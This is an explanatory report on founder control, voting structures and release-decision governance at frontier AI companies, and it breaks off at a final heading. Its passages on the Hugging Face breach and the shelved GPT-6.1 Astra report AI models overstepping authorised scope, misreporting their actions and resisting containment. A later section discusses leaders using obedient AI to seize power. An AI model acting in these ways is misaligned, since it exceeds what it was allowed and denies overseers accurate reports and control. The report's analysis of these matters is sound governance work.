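# Key-person risk and founder control in frontier AI companies

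## What founder control and key-person risk are, and who controls the main AI developers

Founder control is the ability of one or a few founders to determine a company's shareholder votes, board seats or major decisions. Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer if a particular person left, died or became unable to work. Young companies often have both, and many advanced AI developers are young and still run by their founders.

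Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip company Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026, as NVIDIA announced. The company lost someone it relied on and was left with an interim chief executive while it searched for a permanent one. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors put him back in the job within four days, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

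### Shareholders, directors and officers

Most large American corporations have chosen Delaware's company law, which usually divides decisions among shareholders, directors and officers. Shareholders own the company, elect the directors, and vote on a few very large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets who has which votes. Even someone with 60% of the votes cannot, as a shareholder, order an engineer to delay a product. The directors, acting together as the board, oversee the business and appoint the officers. The officers, led by the chief executive, decide everything else. At an AI developer, that includes which models to train, how much computing power to use for safety tests, and whether to sell a finished model, unless the board has reserved one of those choices for itself.

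A company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority vote. Shareholders cannot do this directly, but they can replace the directors, and the new directors can appoint a different chief executive. A person who controls most of the shareholder votes therefore usually has indirect control over who holds the job. Charters can slow this process, for example by staggering directors' terms so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. They can also give someone other than the general body of shareholders the power to fill board seats, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

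The arrangement stops working as a check when the chief executive also holds a majority of shareholder votes. The directors can still vote to dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive can remove them. They can advise or embarrass the chief executive, or resign in public, but they probably cannot win a dispute.

### Votes and profits

A share normally carries both a vote and a claim on profits, so someone who owns a tenth of a company gets a tenth of each. Companies can separate the two, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done so more thoroughly than most. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, provides for a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. It is a special share, meaning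 one with defined voting or appointment rights and little or no economic value. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold stock with a full claim on profits and almost no votes.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares, and gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and control more than half of its votes. The difference between a holder's share of the votes and share of the company's value is called the voting gap, and here it is at least 40 percentage points. The gap matters because a controller with a small stake bears only a small part of the loss from a bad decision, while the other owners bear the rest and cannot reverse the decision.

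Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, calls a company like this a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), and its outside shareholders bought knowing that they could not outvote the founders.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

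Public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors who turn down profit. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model on safety grounds, a shareholder would find it hard to argue in court that the board had betrayed its duty. Outsiders get much less protection. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less. Directors must consider people harmed by the company's AI systems, but those people cannot sue to make them do so. PBC status also doesn't change who elects the board, so a founder with a majority of the votes can still choose the directors.

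### Hard to remove, hard to replace

Founder control creates idiosyncratic risk, the chance that one person's beliefs, interests or errors become company policy because nobody can stop that person. When a key person leaves, key-person risk turns into a succession shock, the disruption that follows an unplanned change of leader. A company can have a lot of founder control and little key-person risk, or the reverse, though people tend to talk about both as one worry about powerful founders.

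Jensen Huang held roughly 3.5% of Nvidia's shares, according to Thoelcke's *What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?* (2026), and did not have voting control. The board could therefore act when a personal scandal broke, and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reported that it had been preparing to oust him before he resigned. Replacing him was harder because the company had no clear successor in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026), and in November the board turned to its chief financial officer as a stopgap. Wall Street analysts expected the loss to hurt the company, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals* (2026).

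"Easy to remove" needs some qualification even here. In the same January article, Bloomberg Law considered Huang unlikely to be fired anytime soon, which was a fair guess given the company's results. Until the scandal, that success had protected him without any extra votes.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, gave up their executive posts at its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019 but kept shares with extra votes. Sundar Pichai has run Alphabet since. Page and Brin can still win a shareholder vote together, so they are about as hard to remove from control as anyone in the industry, but Alphabet's daily business no longer depends on either of them.

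Demis Hassabis had the opposite position inside the same group. A founder who has sold the company can be central to its research and still hold the job at someone else's discretion. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and led it until Google changed the leadership in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in separate messages, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change alongside model delays and a run of prominent departures.

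Altman's return to OpenAI fits neither pattern neatly. Shareholder votes did not matter in 2023, because a nonprofit board had the final say and had used it to remove him. But the company was unwilling to go on without him. Founder control can therefore rest on loyalty as well as shares, so a company's charter does not show how much control its founder has.

### Who controls whom, December 2026

The table covers ten developers. Those not yet introduced are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI start-up xAI in 2026; Microsoft; DeepSeek in China; Mistral in France; and two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. "Undisclosed" means that the company has published no prospectus or shareholder circular containing this information.

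| Company | Who can win a shareholder vote | Who picks the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% | The OpenAI Foundation picks all of them | The board, which the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | The seven co-founders, if most of them agree | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of seven; the co-founders' votes decide the other three | The board, where the trust's four directors are a majority |
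| Google DeepMind | No vote of its own; at Alphabet, Page and Brin together | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin | Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai; Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | The board on paper; Zuckerberg can replace the board |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk | Musk | In practice, nobody against Musk's wishes |
| Microsoft | No single holder | Shareholders at large, normally from the board's own nominees | The board |
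| DeepSeek | Probably Liang Wenfeng, the founder | Undisclosed; probably Liang | Undisclosed; probably Liang alone |
| Mistral | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; press reports in 2025 gave Murati a deciding vote on the board |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft tell their shareholders every year who holds how many votes, and Anthropic now has a prospectus. As of June 2026, OpenAI had submitted its listing papers confidentially to the US securities regulator but had not settled on a date, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Outsiders cannot read that filing, so it remains unclear how votes on general matters are divided among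 OpenAI's investors. The DeepSeek row relies on Chinese company records from early 2025, when Liang had a large majority, which any outside investment since then would have reduced.

The last column is based on the ordinary rule that a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Charters and employment contracts can add conditions, and the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are more complicated than the table shows.

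Under the ordinary rule, the trust's four directors at Anthropic could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the company's seven co-founders. But the prospectus gives the trust this power over the board only "generally", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the exceptions as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust could win a dispute with the founders only if a large share of employees supported it or stayed neutral. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to end up running Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make the answer in the table outdated.

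The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, a stronger power than earlier restructuring plans would have left it. But many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the board of the business, Stokel-Walker reports, so using that power in a crisis would require people to overrule a company they help to direct.

Control is simpler at Meta and SpaceX. At each, one person can win shareholder votes, shape the board and run the company, with no trust or foundation between that person and the company. Microsoft is the closest in the table to an ordinary company because no founder controls it and its board can replace the chief executive without anyone else's permission.

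### Why the question matters more at an AI developer

Many ordinary companies have a controlling founder, and there is a reasonable case for leaving them alone. Investors know about the control when they buy shares, pay less if they dislike it, and bear most of the losses if the founder blunders. This argument depends on the losses falling on people who agreed to take the risk.

AI developers themselves say that the losses might not fall only on shareholders. Anthropic's listing papers warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes. Mowshowitz thinks the papers play the danger down, because they mention existential risk only briefly and treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mostly as a routine engineering matter. Even so, Anthropic has told prospective investors that its product could harm people who will never own its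 shares and so can't ask for a lower share price to offset the risk.

Under OpenAI's own safety rules, an internal advisory group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. A safety committee within the nonprofit can halt a release, but the rules do not require its approval in advance. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releases, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not recall any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

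This creates a key-person risk that Nvidia did not face. An interim chief executive at a chip company takes over customers and a product schedule, but one at OpenAI would be responsible for release decisions from the first day, possibly with a model awaiting release, and might lack the technical background or the standing with staff to block it.

Founder control can also favour caution. A founder whom investors cannot dismiss can shelve a lucrative model, and the prospectus presents Anthropic's unusual structure as serving its commitment to safety. A widely held company with an impatient board might well release sooner. But this protection lasts only while the founder's judgement stays sound, because the founder's votes also prevent anyone else from stopping a release.

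Slow oversight makes this worse. Shareholders usually vote once a year, and a board may need weeks to gather the facts and find the courage to act. That delay is tolerable when the mistake is a failed product, which the next chief executive can withdraw. But DeepSeek and Mistral let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their models, and once copies have spread, no later board or chief executive can recall them.

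## How one person's judgement becomes company policy

Like anyone, a chief executive who alone decides whether a model is safe enough to release will sometimes be wrong. With nobody to moderate those decisions, the company becomes as bold or as timid as its chief executive. Adding more people to the decision can make extreme choices less likely, but how much it helps depends on who they are and whether their agreement is required.

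### Averaging several opinions

Suppose that several people each estimate how dangerous a model is. Every estimate is off by some error, and those errors have a typical size, or spread, of s. If n people average their estimates, the spread of the average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

where r is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake gives no hint of another's, and 1 if everybody always makes the same mistake. In effect, each error has a part that the whole group shares and a part that belongs to one person. Averaging shrinks the personal part and leaves the shared part alone.

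Seven directors with unrelated errors would bring the spread down to 0.38s. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the spread is 0.86s, hardly better than the s of one person deciding alone. Even a thousand such directors would only bring it down to 0.84s. Two people with unrelated errors reach 0.71s, so a chief executive gains more from one outsider with separate information than from six colleagues who have read the same memos.

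The difference is larger for rare, severe mistakes. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve, and that disaster happens only when the company underestimates the danger by at least two standard deviations of one person's error. One person makes a mistake that large about 2.3% of the time, and seven like-minded people about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 the figure is below 0.1%, and with no correlation it is below one in ten million. The last figure is unrealistic, because people at one company look at the same test results, face the same commercial pressure and are often old friends.

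OpenAI made a shared error of this kind in 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A larger committee relying on the same estimate would probably have left the monitoring off too.

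The formula also gives everyone equal weight, but advisers have only the weight the chief executive gives them. If the chief executive puts half the weight on a personal view and half on the average of six advisers with unrelated errors, the spread is 0.54s. It is s again if the chief executive consults the advisers but ignores their advice.

### Requiring a second approval

A release is a yes-or-no decision, so a different model fits it better. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models an organisation that has to choose among many proposed projects, some good and some bad. The reviewers approve most good projects and a few bad ones, and they tell one another only their verdicts.

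Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If a project needs approval from two independent reviewers, 64% of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of bad ones (0.2 × 0.2) get through. The company accepts four-fifths fewer bad projects than it would with one reviewer, but it also rejects another 16 of every 100 good ones. If approval from either reviewer is enough, 96% of good projects pass, but so do 36% of bad ones.

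Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that a company should require both approvals if the projects on which two reviewers disagree lose money on average. With the percentages above, reviewers disagree about good and bad projects equally often. If nine models in ten are good, a second approval is therefore worthwhile once one bad release loses more than nine good ones earn. An ordinary app is unlikely to meet that condition, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid would meet it easily.

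All of this assumes that the second reviewer is independent. If that reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, 12% of bad projects pass instead of 4%.

How a company picks its reviewers matters for the same reason. Sah and Stiglitz compared an organisation in which the person at the top chooses both a successor and the next subordinate with one in which each person chooses only their own successor. The first is more likely to end up with two competent people, but also more likely to end up with two incompetent ones. A follow-up paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralised. If a chief executive appoints the people who review safety, a good one will probably choose good reviewers and a poor one will probably choose poor reviewers,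 so the review will probably be weakest when the chief executive's judgement is poor and the company most needs it.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested whether powerful chief executives make company results more variable. They studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999 and used three signs of power: the chief executive was a founder, was the only executive on the board, or held the top titles without a separate president or chief operating officer. Monthly share returns were about 22% more volatile at companies run by a founder, after allowing for the company's size, age, debt and industry and the chief executive's shareholding. The other two signs had weaker effects.

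On average, founder-run companies earned more on their assets than other companies and had higher market values relative to book value. The companies with the most powerful chief executives had both the best and the worst share performance, as the averaging model would predict.

The effect almost vanished in industries where managers have little discretion, such as petroleum products, and was strong where they have a lot. AI development almost certainly belongs in the second group, because its products change quickly and the rules governing it are new.

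Volatility was no different at companies where the chief executive helped to choose new directors, which suggests that board appointments may not solve the problem. Adams and colleagues point out that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so a more independent board may not involve more people in the decision.

The study cannot fully rule out the reverse explanation, that volatile businesses attract founders or keep them longer. Adams and colleagues ran further tests on this and concluded only that their results were consistent with power causing volatility. Their sample is also limited to companies in the 1998 Fortune 500. It leaves out founders whose bets had failed badly by then, so the true effect may be larger.

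Personal style seems to matter even among hired managers. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed slightly more than 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies, covering about 600 companies. Managers' identities explained an additional four percentage points or more of the variation in company policy on average, and about 11 points for the number of acquisitions, even after allowing for each company's usual behaviour. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile for effect on acquisitions reduced that by 0.49, and one at the 75th percentile added 0.44.

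To check whether these managers were joining companies that had already decided to change course, Bertrand and Schoar reran their analysis as if each manager had arrived three years earlier. The link between a manager's behaviour at the two companies almost disappeared. They still do not claim to have measured a causal effect, since boards don't hire at random and may choose people for their style. Their method also leaves out founders who have run only one company, including Mark Zuckerberg and most of the other people discussed here, because it can't separate the founder's habits from the company's.

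Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) extended this result to risk in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, finding that managers' identities help to explain how exposed a company is to market-wide swings. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory of why managers' influence might be greater in complicated businesses. Managers have limited attention and focus it on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different companies. A chief executive who came up through product development may examine the product evidence more closely than the safety evidence.

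Bris and Zargari concluded that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns (summarised in Board Agenda, 2021). This should temper the usual talk of genius founders, but it is less reassuring about safety. Share prices mostly follow the economy and the industry, while a decision to release a particular model does not. A chief executive could have very little effect on returns in nearly every year and still make a single release decision that matters enormously.

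### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's rules are unusually explicit in leaving the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, that person also appoints the members of the internal Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions on the group's behalf. The chief executive or delegate may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and the same person decides whether to adopt them.

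The board can reverse a decision, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. A release goes ahead unless one of them intervenes, whereas in Sah and Stiglitz's model it would need a second approval first. Intervening in time requires information that mostly comes from the people who made the decision.

The evidence reaching the advisory group also comes from staff who work under the chief executive. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Either way, the framework makes leadership responsible for resourcing the safety work, so an executive who wanted less of it could easily reduce it by giving it fewer resources.

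The other four large developers have also published policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all five developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. The policies differ more over who decides what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

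| Developer | Version of the policy | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | The chief executive or a delegate, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board; the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | October 2024; since rewritten | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, who inform the board and the trust first | No veto in the policy; the board has its general powers |
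| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Internal safety councils | Presumably Sundar Pichai, as Alphabet's chief executive |
| Meta | 2025 | Senior leaders, after internal review | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | August 2025 | No named final decider; "risk owners" handle particular hazards | Elon Musk |

Anthropic's older rule came closest to requiring a second approval, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree. But both were co-founders. Dario Amodei was chief executive, and Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Two people who left the same employer to start a company together, and who both have a stake in its success, are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Google DeepMind's councils involve more people in the decision, but all of them work for the company whose product they are judging.

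*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares such policies with practice in older industries and recommends dividing the work. One person should be responsible for managing each risk, the board should oversee management's decisions, and an independent audit function should be able to challenge both. It also recommends that regulators, ideally rather than developers, set the level of risk that society will accept. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and aircraft makers have to meet that limit. At OpenAI, the chief executive's duties include "accepting any residual risks", so the same person decides how much risk is tolerable and whether a given model stays within that limit.

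### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to power ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

According to Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation.

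A tendency to overstep is especially worrying in a model with strong hacking skills. Four weeks earlier, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical", its highest rating and one that no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably about as capable.

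The rules did not require OpenAI to give up a major product launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that a potentially misaligned model is safe because it shares human values, because it follows instructions, because monitoring would catch it, or because it lacks the access to do harm. The failed tests weakened the first two arguments. An executive eager to launch could have relied on the other two, especially since OpenAI had just introduced monitoring that checks every token (a fragment of text) the model handles. This monitoring takes about 20% more computing. Leadership gave up the launch anyway, which is evidence that a company can refuse profitable work under rules that leave the choice to one person.

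It is weaker evidence about the rules themselves, because the same rules would have let the same person release the model. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 but was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The board could have insisted on updating the framework first, but the framework did not require it to.

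In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company should not make such a decision. The two models support that view up to a point. A public authority with its own testers would make errors less correlated with the company's, and it could be given the power to require its approval. It would also block some good AI models, and a regulator that relied on the developer's test results would add much less than its legal powers suggest.

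### Do developers with a single controller behave worse?

Critics of founder control sometimes argue that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, have been more careless about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where more people share control. Perhaps the people who end up with sole control of an AI company tend to be risk-takers, or optimists about safety.

Six companies are weak evidence. If control had nothing to do with safety, the three single-controller companies would still take the bottom three places in a safety ranking one time in twenty. Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the people making the argument already knew the companies' reputations when they grouped them. The grouping is also debatable. If companies are grouped by who makes the release decision, OpenAI belongs with the single-controller companies, and the model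 that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. Meta and xAI spent years trying to catch up with the leaders, which is a reason to cut corners whoever is in charge. Meta and DeepSeek built much of their reputation on downloadable models, which they cannot monitor after release. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and researchers who care about safety prefer to work with others who do. The record is therefore only weak evidence that control by one person is dangerous.

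A better argument doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Suppose that five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving its release, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 67%. If one of the five is instead controlled by a founder who always refuses, the chance falls only to 59%. If that founder always approves, it rises to 100%. A reckless founder changes the risk more than a cautious one does because any developer can release a dangerous model, but none can stop the others from doing so.

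Recklessness at one company can also spread to others. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

This argument assumes that the developers are roughly level. If one company is far ahead, its founder's refusal could delay a dangerous capability for everyone, which strengthens the case for founders whom investors cannot remove. Defenders of founder control add that if the industry is heading for disaster, more variety is welcome because somebody might do something different. That is fair if the person who acts differently runs the leading company and is right, but someone choosing a governance structure in advance cannot count on either.

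### Staff who can refuse

Employees also have power over releases, though formal rules leave them out. Models don't yet train, test or deploy themselves, so a chief executive needs hundreds of skilled people to go along with a decision. Those people can argue, delay, resign or talk to reporters. OpenAI's framework gives employees the right to raise concerns and to request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, but no vote.

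How well employees' leverage checks a chief executive depends on what the employees want. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Employees who admire their leader will reinforce that leader's judgement, even when it is wrong.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

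Widespread doubt among the people who would have to carry out a release makes it harder for any chief executive to push one through. However, "many" is not an exact number, and people who are afraid may not refuse to take part.

The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use can also weaken employees' ability to act as a check on the company, because a powerful model that never reaches customers can still do the engineering, testing and monitoring that give them leverage.

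*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about the seizure of political power, but its reasoning also covers the heads of AI companies. Anyone who wants to abuse power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI systems that can do those people's jobs and that obey one leader would remove that need. A chief executive could then overrule worried staff by giving their work to AI, and might never have to persuade anyone.

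AI would have to replace a large share of a company's staff before its leaders could ignore employees' objections. A company that has automated most of its coding may still depend on a few dozen people who understand its safety tests, and leaders can find such a group harder to ignore than a larger one that is easy to replace. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse seriously harmful orders, including orders from the company's own leaders, which is one of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose. But the leader's own employees would do the training, so it would limit a chief executive only if someone outside that chain of command could inspect it and check that nobody had secretly removed the refusals.

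## How shares with extra votes keep founders in control

Outside shareholders can't replace the board at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, because the founders hold most of the votes through dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while insiders hold shares with ten. Fortune (2026) reported that founders' shares usually carry ten or even 20 votes, and that companies tend to present the arrangement as a way for founders to think long term.

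### How small a stake is enough

Suppose that a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, that each of these carries k votes, and that everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then has kf votes against 1 − f for everybody else, and wins when

kf > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1)

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs more than half of the company's shares to control the vote. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the threshold falls to one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. At 20 votes each, it is 4.8%.

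Non-voting shares lower the threshold for control further. If a fraction z of the shares carries no votes, the threshold becomes (1 − z)/(k + 1). Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports 5,438 million non-voting Class C shares. That is about 45% of Alphabet's total, so its threshold is about 5%. Google created this class in 2014, which has let it issue shares to staff without reducing its founders' share of the votes. If each Class C share carried one vote, Page and Brin would have only about 40% of the votes today. Investors paid less for the shares without votes. Google had promised compensation if the new shares traded well below the voting ones, and it paid about $522 million in 2015.

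A share with extra votes normally turns into a one-vote share when its holder sells it. This stops a founder from selling control piece by piece, but it also increases the voting power of insiders who don't sell. Each time an early investor sells a ten-vote share, nine votes disappear, and everyone else's percentage of the vote rises. SpaceX warns investors about this effect.

Low turnout among holders of one-vote shares also helps founders. Meta (2026) reported that 342 million ten-vote shares and 1,758 million one-vote shares were represented at its annual meeting in May 2026. Ten-vote shares carry about 61% of Meta's total votes, but they carried 66% of the votes represented at the meeting.

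### What the controllers hold

The last column of the table gives the smallest stake that would still leave the controller with a majority of votes, assuming other insiders kept their ten-vote shares.

| Company | Controller | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Smallest stake that keeps a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% | About 9% |
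| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly a tenth | About 53% | About 5.6%, all in ten-vote shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 46%, or 40% without unvested shares | About 82% | About 12% |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% in early 2025 | Probably the same | Just over 50% |

The Meta row combines the number of shares in each class, from Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), with holdings from its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which shows that directors and officers hold 341.8 million of the 342.4 million ten-vote shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's. He could sell about a third of his stake and still hold a majority of the votes.

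Page and Brin have less room to sell. Together they hold about 750 million ten-vote shares, and they would lose their majority if they sold more than about 70 million. They can sell non-voting shares without losing any votes. The estimate of their economic stake comes from a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the investor network's database.

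SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June listing, put Musk's share of the votes at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that the banks had done so.

Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion shares from a performance award he has not yet earned. A billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Without these shares, he would have about 78% of the votes.

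### Removing a founder, and inheriting the votes

Meta's board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors. He would have some protection even if the ten-vote shares lost their majority, because directors would then move from one-year terms to staggered three-year terms, and only the board could fill vacancies. Outside shareholders with a majority would need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

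Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds 91.6% of them. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which the overseers of several pension funds pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself.

Class B holders also elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. That is five seats on the current board of eight. The one-vote shares have no say in those seats, so Musk could lose the majority of all votes and still choose most of the board. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, so he would need only slightly more than that, or about 3.6% of the company, to control the Class B vote. He wouldn't have to wait for an annual meeting, because Class B holders can act by written consent.

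Page and Brin hold no executive office, so they have no executive job to lose. They sit on the board, and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both as nominees for another term.

The three companies differ most over what happens when a founder dies. Under the terms Google published when it listed in 2004, which Alphabet inherited, a founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares at death. Each founder may instead leave voting control to the other, but only for nine months. If one died and the shares converted, the survivor would have about 35% of the votes, assuming the two hold equal amounts, which would give them a lot of influence but no longer control.

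Meta warns in its annual reports that if Zuckerberg died, his shares would pass to people or entities he has designated. Its charter exempts transfers to family members and family trusts from conversion, so his heirs could probably keep the ten votes per share. SpaceX's charter makes similar exceptions for relatives, trusts, some charities and succession planning. Musk's estate would presumably lose his unvested award, which depends on continued employment, but would still have far more than half of the votes. At both companies, the founder's death could disrupt leadership and give control to people whom no investor chose and who may know little about AI.

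### What the stock exchange does not require

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay, or an annual evaluation of those committees. It still needs an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

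Meta qualifies for the exemption but says it has chosen to keep a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee. Eleven of its 12 board nominees in 2026 counted as independent. SpaceX uses the exemption. Its board considers five of its eight directors independent, but its pay and nominations committee includes Antonio Gracias, an investor in the company whom the board does not consider independent.

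The difference may matter less than it seems, because at both companies the chief executive can remove directors. Exchange rules cover jobs, contracts and family ties that could compromise a director's judgement, but not who can remove the director.

### An AI decision at each company

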